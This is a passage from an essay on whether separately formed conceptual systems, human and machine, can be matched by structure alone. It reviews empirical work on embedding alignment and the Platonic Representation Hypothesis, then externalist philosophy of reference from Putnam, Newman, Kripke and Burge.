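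However, anchors can be ambiguous. In Quine's example, someone says "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit, and the word might mean the animal, its ears, its colour or the grass it is eating. A listener who already has all of these concepts needs to know how "gavagai" relates to other words to work out which one the speaker meant.

### Text, images and sounds

Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, tested whether systems that were not made by copying carry the same kind of signal. They built one system from a very large collection of web pages, one from about nine million photographs and one from about two million ten-second audio clips. For each system, they counted how often things occur together in the same stretch of text, photograph or clip, and turned the counts into vectors, as with early word vectors.

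Roads and Love calculated an alignment correlation for each matching between two systems, the rank correlation between the similarities in one system and the corresponding similarities in the other. They took up to 10,000 matchings at each level of accuracy, from nearly all wrong to nearly all right, and found that more accurate matchings tended to have higher alignment correlations. The correlation between accuracy and alignment was 0.99 for text with images, and 0.92 for text with audio and for images with audio. As in the simulations, the number of concepts made a large difference. For text with images, the correlation between accuracy and alignment was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300.

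Exchanging two fruits, two birds or two musical instruments lowered the alignment by 0.16% on average, while exchanging members of different groups, such as a pear and a violin, lowered it by 1.31%. The errors in a slightly wrong matching are therefore likely to be between closely related concepts, such as a dog and a wolf. Structure helps least in telling these concepts apart, but confusing them also does the least damage to a conversation.

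The correct matching doesn't always have the highest score. Roads and Love call a wrong matching "misleading" if it fits better than the correct one, and they measure alignment strength from 0, where every wrong matching is misleading, to 1, where none is. With ten concepts, two systems had an average strength of only 0.50. Adding a third system raised it to 0.61, because a wrong matching that happens to fit text and images often doesn't fit sounds. With 59 concepts, the third system raised it only from 0.945 to 0.954. Small systems also had higher alignment strength when they used words that children learn early (0.65 for the smallest set, compared with 0.53 for words chosen at random). Roads and Love suggest that children may learn these words first because the concepts are easy to align, or that adults choose them for that reason.

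Two features of the study weaken its result. First, Roads and Love counted labels that people and computer programs had given the photographs and clips, so the image and audio systems already contained human categories before any matching began. When they repeated the analysis with vectors that a network had computed from pixels without labels, the alignment strength was still fairly high. Second, they scored matchings whose accuracy they already knew and did not search for the best one. At a strength of 0.95, some wrong matchings still fit better than the right one, and a search could end on any of them.

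### Searching for the best match

Many researchers now search with a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, used it to translate words between languages without a dictionary, by comparing the distances among the words of one language with the distances among the words of the other. The method looks for the assignment Γ that gives the smallest value of

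Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where the sum runs over all concepts *i* and *j* in the first system and all *k* and *l* in the second. Γᵢₖ is the amount of weight that goes from concept *i* to concept *k*. If every concept sends all its weight to a single partner, this is the scoring rule from the animal example in another form. With four concepts each weight is ¼ and the sum counts every pair twice, so the best matching scores 2 × 0.35/16, or about 0.04, and the one that exchanges the dog and the wolf scores about 0.39.

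This method also lets a concept divide its weight among several partners. One can then improve a matching by small adjustments instead of jumping from one complete assignment to another, and read the final weights as probabilities. The search may still miss the lowest value, because it can get stuck in a solution that no small adjustment improves. Researchers therefore start it hundreds of times from random assignments and keep the result with the lowest value, which they can do without knowing any of the right answers. A weakness of the method in this form, which ABSURDIST doesn't share, is that all of a concept's weight must be assigned, so Joan's truffles must get a partner even if John has no suitable concept.

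Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report that their translations were about as good as those of the best dictionary-free methods of the time. For very large vocabularies, they match only some of the words this way, then use those matches to rotate one whole space onto the other, much as if they had been given anchors.

### Colours

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, applied the method to people and machines. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness to rate how different two colours looked, using pairs from a set of 93. They gave the same task to two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, identifying each colour by its hex code, the six-character code used in web pages. For comparison, they also calculated the distances between colours in two standard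 colour models. RGB describes a colour by its red, green and blue light, and LAB is designed to approximate human judgements of colour difference.

The table compares each system with the average ratings of people with typical colour vision. The correlation is calculated using the known pairing of colours between the two. The last column gives the percentage of the 93 colours that the matching method paired correctly without that information. Random pairing would get about 1% right.

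| System | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

A correlation is a poor guide to whether one could find the matching. LAB correlates with human ratings almost as well as GPT-4 does, but the method matched four of LAB's colours and 85 of GPT-4's. Two systems can correlate well because both place reds far from blues, yet disagree about the small differences needed to tell one red from another. So although Laakso and Cottrell's networks had correlations above 0.8, that doesn't show that anyone could have matched their colours without being told which sample was which.

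It is less clear what the GPT-4 figure shows about GPT-4 itself. The prompt mentioned how people describe colours, and the model had presumably read a great deal about colour, so it may have predicted human ratings without organising its own states in the same way. Kawakita and colleagues note that they couldn't examine its internal vectors. A version of GPT-4 that received patches of colour instead of codes did slightly less well. The human ratings were averaged over hundreds of people, which makes them smoother than any one person's judgements.

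The last row is the most interesting for whether concepts can be shared. Colour-blind people learn colour words from the same community as everyone else, and they can discuss red wine or a green light without anyone thinking that the subject has changed. But the method matched only seven of their 93 colours with those of people with typical vision, far fewer than it matched for a language model. The ratings concern how colours look, which is only part of anyone's concept of red. Even so, if sharing a concept requires recoverable structure, then either most colour-blind people lack the ordinary concept of red, or the requirement applies to a larger network that includes more than how things look. The second option seems better, and in any case these speakers have plenty of anchors in the labels they share with others.

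### Objects

Colours vary along only a few dimensions. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) tried the same method on images of 1,854 objects. The human distances came from 4.7 million judgements in which people picked the odd one out of three images. The machine distances came from the internal representations of 27 image networks, three of them untrained.

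Some of the trained networks had learned to name the object in a photograph, using labels from people. Others had learned from photographs alone, for instance by giving similar vectors to two altered copies of one picture. A third group, called CLIP, had learned to match captions to images. Ordinary correlations with the human distances differed little between these groups. They were around 0.4 for most networks in each of the first two groups and around 0.5 for CLIP.

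When objects were matched without labels, the best CLIP networks got about 20% of them right, and one reached 26.2%. A random guess is right about once in 1,854 times. A few of the networks trained with labels reached about 10%. No network trained on photographs alone did better than chance, and neither did many of the others.

Takahashi and colleagues also counted how often a network's match was at least in the right category, such as food, vehicle or musical instrument. The best CLIP networks managed this for about half the objects. Networks trained on photographs alone stayed at chance, around 15%, when the researchers picked the solution with the lowest Gromov–Wasserstein value. Some of these networks reached about 25% when the researchers instead picked the solution that agreed best with the right answers, but that requires already having the answers, so it isn't a match found from structure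 alone. A separate analysis showed that these networks did group objects into roughly human categories, about as well as label-trained networks did, but this coarse structure wasn't enough for the search to find the right matches.

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that linguistic information is critical for a fine-grained match. The best evidence is a comparison in which little else changed. Networks of one design matched at chance after learning from a set of photographs without labels. Further training with labels for the same photographs raised two of them to about 10%. CLIP's larger advantage is harder to interpret, because the CLIP networks also learned from different and often much larger image collections. In both cases, the matching step used no labels, but the networks that could be matched had been trained with many verbal labels supplied by people.

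### No examples in common

All these studies gave both systems the same items. Kawakita and colleagues knew that each of the 93 colours had exactly one counterpart, and Roads and Love removed every concept that one of their systems lacked. Knowing that every item has a counterpart is already a kind of outside help. Joan and John lack this help, because they have seen different mushrooms and have no list of the concepts they share.

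Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed this help. They worked with text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector for use in search engines and similar tools. From each of two models they took the vectors of a million short passages, and no passage was in both sets. They then trained a program called vec2vec to translate vectors from one model's space into the other's. Since no vector had a known counterpart, the program couldn't learn by comparing its translations with the right answers. It learned to satisfy some general conditions:

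- A translated vector should look like a genuine one to a second network that tries to tell them apart.
- Translating a vector into the other space and back should return it to where it started.
- The relations among vectors should survive translation.

The conditions depend on one another. For one pair of models, dropping either the round-trip condition or the condition about relations reduced the translator's accuracy from 91% to zero.

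To test a translator, Jha and colleagues translated the vector of a new passage and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 vectors in the other space belonged to that passage. For models built on different base networks, it did in 82% to 100% of cases. The test shows little for models with the same kind of base network, because comparing their vectors directly was already right at least 99% of the time. The Gromov–Wasserstein method found almost none of the matches between models with different base networks, even though Jha and colleagues gave it the vectors of the same passages from both models. One method may therefore succeed where another fails on the same systems, so the poor scores of LAB and the image networks don't prove that their structure contains too little information to find a match.

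Jha and colleagues take the result as support for a strong version of the idea that separately trained networks converge on one structure. But their further tests show how much the method depends on favourable conditions. Training is unstable. Only three of fifteen attempts to link two unrelated models reached 80% accuracy, compared with fourteen of fifteen for related models. The main results come from the best of several attempts, and someone without paired passages to check against would need another way to recognise a good one. The method also needs a lot of data. In one test, accuracy was 92% with a million vectors from the first model, 81% with 50,000, and 1% with 10,000.

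The subject of the passages also matters. Translators trained on questions and Wikipedia text worked well on most tweets, but on medical records their accuracy between models with different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%. Translation into the space of a CLIP model, which had learned partly from images, was right at most 35% of the time, and for some models almost never. Although the medical records were new to the translators, the two sets of training passages came from the same collection, with no passages in common. A person's experience and a machine's training data don't come from the same collection, so these tests don't show whether structure alone could match the concepts formed from them.

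## Do separately formed systems arrive at the same structure?

Jha and colleagues' translators could work only because the models they linked already had much the same structure. Nobody had designed those models to agree, but they may be alike because they all model the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data and kinds of input, for different purposes. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside world only by the shadows it casts on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and better networks recover more of the world that casts them. If the hypothesis is right, a machine and a person might develop similar conceptual networks without anyone arranging it.

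### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, many internal arrangements work for telling cats from dogs, but far fewer work for a thousand different tasks, so networks that do more tasks have less room to differ. Second, larger networks can compute more functions, which makes them more likely to find the best arrangement if there is one. Third, training tends to favour simple solutions over complicated ones that fit the data equally well, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

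They also work out an idealised case. The world is a series of separate events, and each kind of sensor turns every event into an observation of its own, never giving two events the same observation. A network learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. Under suitable conditions, the similarity it assigns to two observations *a* and *b* settles, apart from a constant, at

log [*P*(*a*,*b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))]

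where *P*(*a*,*b*) is the probability that they occur together, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are their separate probabilities. This quantity is called pointwise mutual information. If clouds and rain occur together four times as often as they would if they were unrelated, it is log 4. Because the sensors only relabel the events, the probabilities are the same for pictures as for words. A network that learns from pictures and one that learns from words therefore end up with the same similarities.

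This result depends heavily on the assumption about sensors. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which calls the Platonic view unmotivated, points out that the assumption makes the similarities identical for every kind of input, so the agreement is built in from the start. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs carry different information. It is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse. They suggest that two networks can then agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share.

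### Two measures of agreement

Most of their evidence comes from the overlap of nearest neighbours. Two systems receive the same *n* items, or *n* pairs such as a picture and its caption. For each item *i*, one finds the *k* items closest to it in system A, *N*ᴬ(*i*), and the *k* closest in system B, *N*ᴮ(*i*). The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

overlap = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*

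If a dog's three nearest neighbours are a wolf, a fox and a cat in one system and a wolf, a cat and a bone in the other, the overlap for the dog is 2/3. The neighbours' order and their distances from the dog don't affect the overlap.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image networks and found that those that could do more tasks agreed more with one another. They then took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to image networks and the captions to language models, and measured how many of the ten nearest neighbours (*k* = 10) the two kinds of system shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with the image networks. But the highest score was only 0.16, so even the best-matched pair shared, on average, fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

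Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the similarities between all pairs of items, much as Laakso and Cottrell used all the distances. Let *K*ᵢⱼ be the similarity of items *i* and *j* in one system, usually calculated by multiplying their vectors number by number and adding up the products, and let *L*ᵢⱼ be their similarity in the other. One centres each table of similarities by subtracting its row and column means and adding back the overall mean. Then, with K̄ and L̄ for the centred tables,

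CKA = Σ K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̄ᵢⱼ² · Σ L̄ᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if the centred similarities in one system are all the same multiple of those in the other. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with this measure. They preferred comparing nearest neighbours, partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

### Scores that arise by chance

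Even unrelated networks get a nonzero score on either measure. If B's neighbours have nothing to do with A's, each of A's *k* neighbours among *n* items still has a probability of *k*/(*n* − 1) of being among B's. This chance level depends only on *k* and *n*, not on the size of the networks. For 10 neighbours among 1,001 items, the expected overlap is 0.01, and Huh and colleagues' best score of 0.16 is about sixteen times that.

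The chance level of CKA rises with the width of the networks being compared. Its numerator amounts to a sum of squared covariances between every feature in one network and every feature in the other. In any limited set of items, two unrelated features will correlate slightly by chance, and because the covariances are squared, each chance correlation raises the score whether it is positive or negative. Wider networks have more features and so more of these correlations. Two unrelated networks with *d* independent and equally variable features each, compared on *n* items, will score about *d*/(*n* + *d*), which is 0.5 for 1,000 features and 1,000 items. The features of real networks are far from independent, so their chance score is lower, but it still rises with width.

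Depth also raises the score that two networks can reach by chance. Researchers don't know beforehand which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Networks with 12 and 24 layers give 288 scores, and networks with 24 and 48 layers give 1,152. The more scores there are, the higher the top one tends to be by chance. Larger networks are usually both wider and deeper, so agreement can seem to grow with size when only the chance level has grown.

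*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrects for both effects by shuffling. It repeatedly pairs the pictures with captions at random and reruns the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold *c* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score *s* then becomes (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), or zero if it is below the threshold. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

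### Neighbourhoods only?

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of an image network and a language model, using the same Wikipedia pictures. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's quality from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge only on which items are near each other.

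But in a set of 1,024 pictures from all over Wikipedia, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very near. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by searching for the same 1,024 items' neighbours in a larger collection of pictures and captions. In a small collection, the image network and the language model may both match a car with any other car. In a large one, the image network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

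With 15 million items to choose from, the overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still more than ten thousand times the chance level, but the image and language systems shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Two image networks, or two language models, kept an overlap of between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. The overlap between pictures and text also stayed stable when *k*, the number of neighbours compared, was set to 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language systems share little beyond broad categories.

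Koepke and colleagues also tested whether short captions explained the limited agreement, using descriptions of up to 500 words. Longer descriptions improved the agreement, but the gains stopped between 100 and 250 words. Measured by a rank correlation of all the distances, agreement between image networks and language models was only 51% to 58% as high as agreement among image networks. The researchers take this to mean that each kind of system has a consistent fine structure, but that this structure differs between the two kinds.

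Their own figures don't fully fit this conclusion. Among pictures of a single class, where only fine differences remain, agreement between pictures and text was 77% to 85% of the level for image networks. For the broad layout of the classes, the correlation was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar image networks. So on this measure the shortfall is about as large for broad structure as for fine structure. Some of it may also come from the inputs, because two language models receive the same words, while an image network and a language model receive different inputs.

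### Links and their lengths

Neighbour overlap differs from CKA in two ways: it uses only close items, and it ignores distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that we can't tell from Gröger and colleagues' results which difference matters. They therefore compare minimum spanning trees, which connect all *n* items with *n* − 1 links whose total length is as small as possible. Their score is the share of links that two trees have in common, so it covers the whole collection but ignores the lengths of the links.

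All 204 pairs of networks shared more links than chance would produce, even after the correction, and larger models generally shared more. You and colleagues conclude that the networks do converge on a global structure. They then added distances by giving each shared link a weight of

e^(−|log(*d*/*d*′)|/τ)

where *d* and *d*′ are its lengths in the two systems, after adjusting for overall scale. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. The table gives the weight of a link that is 10% longer in one system than in the other, and the percentage of the original agreement that remained.

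| τ | Weight of a link with a 10% mismatch | Agreement left, nearest neighbours | Agreement left, spanning trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The last row, which looks like a collapse, sets an extreme standard. At τ = 0.01, even a 1% mismatch removes almost two thirds of a link's weight. The first two rows are what one would expect if shared links typically differed in length by roughly 10% to 20%. Whether that is a lot depends on how much the distances vary overall, and in spaces with many dimensions they often vary little. The effect of model size, reported by You and colleagues, is better evidence. Larger models lose their advantage over smaller ones as the test gets stricter, so networks seem to converge on the same links as they grow, but not on the same lengths.

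### Weaker and stronger criteria

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies reach conflicting conclusions because they use criteria that require different amounts of agreement. One criterion is stronger than another if meeting it guarantees meeting the other. Two systems that agree on every distance also agree on the order of all distances, from the shortest to the longest. If they agree on that order, they have the same nearest neighbours and the same spanning tree, but neither implication holds in reverse. In these terms, Huh and colleagues claim the strongest kind of agreement, but their evidence concerns one of the weakest.

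Shi and colleagues also reanalysed each study's evidence. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that image networks and language models shared. The overlap between trees is therefore mostly nearest-neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. The remaining links, which join the separate clusters, matched more often than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that larger models share more of them. This makes You and colleagues' evidence of global convergence much weaker.

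Shi and colleagues argue, against Koepke and colleagues, that a fixed *k* becomes a finer test as the collection grows, so at least part of the fall in overlap comes from the change of scale. Koepke and colleagues had said much the same, and Shi and colleagues' measurements support the earlier paper's contrast between kinds of system. When the collection grew from 256 pictures to 16,384, the median overlap between image networks and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap fell much more slowly between image networks, and hardly at all between language models that differed only in their random starting points. The finer scale therefore can't explain the steep fall by itself, and the image networks and language models must also disagree at that scale.

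Their criticism of the shuffling correction matters most for the Platonic hypothesis. In CKA, the layers with the most independent features have the highest chance level. If that level rises faster with model size than the real score does, correcting the highest score can reverse the trend. In the LLaMA family of language models, the correlation between size and CKA was 0.68 before the correction and −0.85 after it, though this covers only three sizes. In the Pythia family, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the highest-scoring ones, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they studied.

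The loss of the CKA trend therefore doesn't show that global convergence fails, but the trend is also unreliable where it remains. In the middle layers of one model family, after a standard step that trims extreme values from the vectors, the correlation with size was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without that step, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. So even the neighbour trend, which held after Gröger and colleagues' correction, can depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

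Two systems could put all distances in the same order and differ only in how they stretch them. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple mathematical model when two networks learn the same relations by different training methods. They then tested 136 pairs of real image networks and language models. Allowing any stretch that preserves order typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight-line adjustment did, so these networks differ in which things they place closer together.

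### People, models and monkeys

Agreement among machines doesn't guarantee agreement with people. *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction* (Xu et al., 2025) compared language models with people, using a reversed dictionary task. A model read several descriptions paired with the words they defined, then had to supply the word for a new description. As the model read more examples, its vectors for the described concepts settled into a structure that depended little on which examples it had read. This structure predicted people's judgements of similarity and category membership, and corresponded to patterns of brain activity in people looking at pictures.

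An earlier study by Suresh and colleagues (2023), *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, found less stability. It estimated how people and models organise concepts using several standard tasks, such as listing a thing's features and judging which of two things is more like a third. People's conceptual structure was much the same across tasks, even across languages and cultures. The structure estimated for a model from any one task was fairly close to the human one, but it varied more from task to task than people's did.

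These models are now old, and the two studies may be compatible. A series of examples shows a model what kind of answer to give, which may make its answers more consistent than a single question without examples would. Still, the result raises a problem for any comparison of conceptual roles. If a model's concept of a mushroom has different neighbours when the model lists features and when it judges similarity, there may be no single place in its network of concepts to compare with the place of Joan's concept in hers. People's judgements also shift with context, but apparently less than models' do.

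Monkeys make a useful comparison because they learn nothing from human writing. In *Comparison of Object Recognition Behavior in Human and Monkey* (2015), Rajalingham, Schmidt and DiCarlo trained two rhesus monkeys to recognise 24 kinds of object in computer-generated pictures. The monkeys tended to confuse the same objects that people confuse, and pixel similarity did not explain the pattern. The experimenters chose the categories and rewarded correct answers, but they did not train the monkeys to make particular mistakes.

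### Same distances, different features

Two systems can also score high on neighbour overlap and CKA when they respond to entirely different properties. Suppose one network sorts pictures by outline alone, another sorts them by surface texture alone, and both are given pictures of sparrows, ducks, trout and salmon. The birds have similar outlines and all have feathers, and the fish have similar outlines and all have scales, so both networks will place the sparrow near the duck and far from the trout. A picture of a sparrow-shaped object with scales would expose the difference, because the first network would put it with the birds and the second with the fish.

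In ordinary photographs, outline and texture usually go together, so a system that relies on outline can get a high similarity score with one that relies on texture. This is why Dujmović and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about mechanism from similarity scores. Shuffling the pairs doesn't solve the problem, because it only controls for chance agreement, and outline and texture are systematically related. To find out whether two systems use the same properties, researchers have to test them on items that separate those properties, such as a sparrow with scales.

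Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a further difficulty, which they take from Fodor. Dogs normally cause a certain state in a system, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. The state might represent dogs, in which case the horse produced an error, or it might represent both dogs and badly lit horses. Even if two systems agreed on every distance and made the same errors, that would not settle what the state represents in either of them. Landau and Keren think the evidence supports only the claim that networks trained on large collections of data develop similar useful structures, which is more modest than the Platonic claim.

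### One world or human data?

Much of that data comes from people. Photographers choose what to photograph, and writers choose what to mention. Pointwise mutual information depends on how often observations occur together, whatever the reason. If cats and sofas often appear together in photographs and in stories, networks that learn from either will put them close together, regardless of how often real cats are near sofas. Huh and colleagues' idealised argument would therefore also predict convergence on structure that reflects the habits of the people who produced the data. Koepke and colleagues say the broad agreement they found is to be expected from overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could push networks towards human-like structure even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

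Some of the agreement is harder to explain in this way. Huh and colleagues counted how often colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, without using any words. A map of colours based on these counts looks much like a map of how people perceive colours, and like maps based on the colour words in language models. People chose the photographs but had little control over which shades lie side by side on a leaf or in a sunset. The comparison with words covers only 20 colours, though, and rests mainly on how alike the maps look. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence among networks that learn to predict how a visual scene will change, but with limits that depend on the network's design.

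Takahashi and colleagues' results suggest that much of the finer detail comes from human data. Networks trained only on photographs grouped objects into roughly human categories, but only networks also trained on labels or captions could be matched with people object by object. Perhaps a network can learn to separate animals from vehicles from images alone, but learns from language which of the many differences among animals people care about.

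The monkeys' errors count against the view that all agreement with people comes from human writing. They don't show that the world alone produced that agreement, because monkeys and humans have inherited very similar eyes and brains. A better test would use a machine with unfamiliar sensors, trained on recordings that nobody had selected or labelled. If the machine still grouped things roughly as people do, the structure of the world would be the most likely reason.

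The two explanations also predict different things about existing language models. If the models' agreement with people comes mainly from human writing, it should be weakest for things that people rarely write about, however regular those things are. If it comes mainly from the world, the agreement should depend less on how much people have written about a thing and more on how much the model's data reveals about it, even indirectly.

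## What does causal contact with the thing add?

Suppose a machine's conceptual network matched Joan's, either because both reflect the same world or because the machine learned from human data. We could then say which of its concepts corresponds to her concept of mushrooms. But the case of the Martins' two Alices suggests that this wouldn't show that the machine's concept is about mushrooms, because what a concept is about is a matter of how a system relates to the world, not how it relates to another system.

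### Twin Earth

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagines Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth that even has people who speak English. The liquid in its lakes and rain tastes like water and quenches thirst, and people there call it "water", but it is a different chemical compound, whose long formula Putnam abbreviates to XYZ.

In 1750, nobody on Earth or Twin Earth knows that the liquid called "water" is H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. We can suppose that Oscar, on Earth, and Twin Oscar, on Twin Earth, are exactly alike in their beliefs, feelings and inner speech. Laakso and Cottrell's method would then give a correlation of 1 between their networks. Yet Oscar's word "water" applies to H₂O and Twin Oscar's applies to XYZ. Putnam concludes that what is in a speaker's head doesn't determine what a word is about.

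Putnam argues that an English speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have been making a mistake, though nobody could yet have corrected it. One might object that the word applied to both liquids then, and that its meaning narrowed when chemists analysed water. Putnam answers by describing how someone might teach the word. She points at a glass and says "this liquid is called water", assuming that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what people around her call water. If it turns out to hold gin, she withdraws the lesson. Otherwise, the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as the sample, and finding out what that is may take any amount of science.

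The human body is mostly water, so the two Oscars can't be exact physical duplicates. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. Both planets have aluminium and molybdenum, but on Twin Earth the names are switched and people make their pots and pans out of molybdenum. Ordinary speakers can't tell the metals apart, though a metallurgist easily could, so a speaker on Earth and one on Twin Earth could be in exactly the same state while thinking about different metals.

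How much such a difference matters may depend on the occasion. In *Comment on Fodor's "Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem"*, Putnam (1982) says he would translate a Twin Earth speaker's "There is a glass of water on the table" word for word. Whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating.

### Newman's objection

An argument older than Twin Earth relies on mathematics instead of our judgement about an imaginary case. In 1927, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that we would then know almost nothing about that world.

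Newman defines two systems as having the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that a relation holds between members of one system exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners. For example, we can map who knows whom in a group by drawing a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. The dots and lines don't have to resemble people or acquaintance.

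Now take a machine with three internal states, *A*, *B* and *C*, which it ranks in that order. They might stand for a mouse, a dog and a horse, ranked by size. But we can relabel them:

| *A* | *B* | *C* | Relation that gives this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | dog | horse | is smaller than |
| horse | dog | mouse | is larger than |
| dog | horse | mouse | has an English name earlier in the alphabet than |
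| mouse | horse | dog | has an English name later in the alphabet than |

Every row preserves all the relations among the three states. The two remaining orders also work if we define a relation by listing the pairs it holds between. Newman argued more generally that any collection of things can have any structure, provided it has the right number of members. So if we learn only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we learn how many things there are and nothing else of importance.

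Newman argues that excluding relations that are mere lists of pairs doesn't help, because once the objects have names, we can construct relations that are trivial but real, like the alphabetical ones in the table. We could count only important relations, but to judge a relation's importance we must know more about it than which things it holds between. Demopoulos and Friedman stress in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* that this difficulty remains even after we have settled which objects we are talking about, as in the example, where everyone agrees that they are a mouse, a dog and a horse.

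Newman thought that Russell could avoid the problem only by admitting that we know at least one relation directly, such as events being next to each other in space and time. Similarly, if we knew that the machine ranked things from small to large, only the first row would fit. But we can't tell from the ranking alone that it is by size.

Adding more concepts doesn't help match a network to the world, although it made matching much easier in Goldstone and Rogosky's simulations. Their program compares two sets of distances that they had already chosen as measures of similarity. Nobody has chosen which relation in the world a network's distances should mirror, so we can relabel the relations along with the objects.

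*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz 2017) distinguishes two readings of Newman's argument. On the first, Russell's theory lets us know only how many objects there are. On the second, we know a definite structure, which is far from trivial, but any relabelling of the objects that preserves this structure fits what we know equally well. Even this more generous reading leaves open what the machine's states are about.

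### Names and chains

Causal contact could settle what structure leaves open. In *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that what a name refers to depends on how the name began and spread, not on who best fits the descriptions speakers associate with it. *The Links of Causal Chains* (Kamp, 2022) explains that, on Kripke's account, someone first gives the name to a person or thing, in what Kripke calls a baptism, and speakers then pass it on. According to Holton (2005), each learner must intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they learned it from.

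Kripke's example is the physicist Richard Feynman. A man who heard the name in the marketplace may know nothing about Feynman's work and be unable to distinguish him from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann. He may not remember where he heard the name. He still refers to Feynman, because a chain of speakers connects his use of the name to Feynman. Some causal theorists add that later uses of a name in the person's presence can strengthen the connection, so the name doesn't depend on the original naming alone.

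Putnam's lesson with the glass of water extends this account to kinds of thing. It also explains how people can use words for kinds they can't recognise. Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are exactly the same. Yet his word "elm" applies to elms and his word "beech" to beeches, because some people in his community can tell them apart. He calls this the division of linguistic labour.

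The elm case is a problem for any theory that relies on conceptual role alone. Putnam's concepts of an elm and a beech differ in little more than their names, like the dog and the wolf that were equally far from everything else. Their relations to his other concepts couldn't determine which of the two matches a botanist's concept of an elm, but the causal chain linking his word "elm" to elms does.

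### Burge's patient

Putnam's examples vary the metal or liquid in the speaker's surroundings. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, varies only what other people mean by a word. His argument has three steps.

A man has had arthritis for years and has many ordinary beliefs about it, such as that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles and that stiff joints are a symptom. He also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

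Second, Burge imagines the same man growing up in a community where "arthritis" also covers various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints. Up to the visit to the doctor, his body, his experiences and the words he hears and speaks are the same. Third, Burge argues that this man has no beliefs about arthritis, since neither he nor anyone around him uses "arthritis" to mean arthritis. When he tells the doctor he has "arthritis" in his thigh, he may well be right. His thoughts differ in content because the people around him use the word differently. This view is called social externalism.

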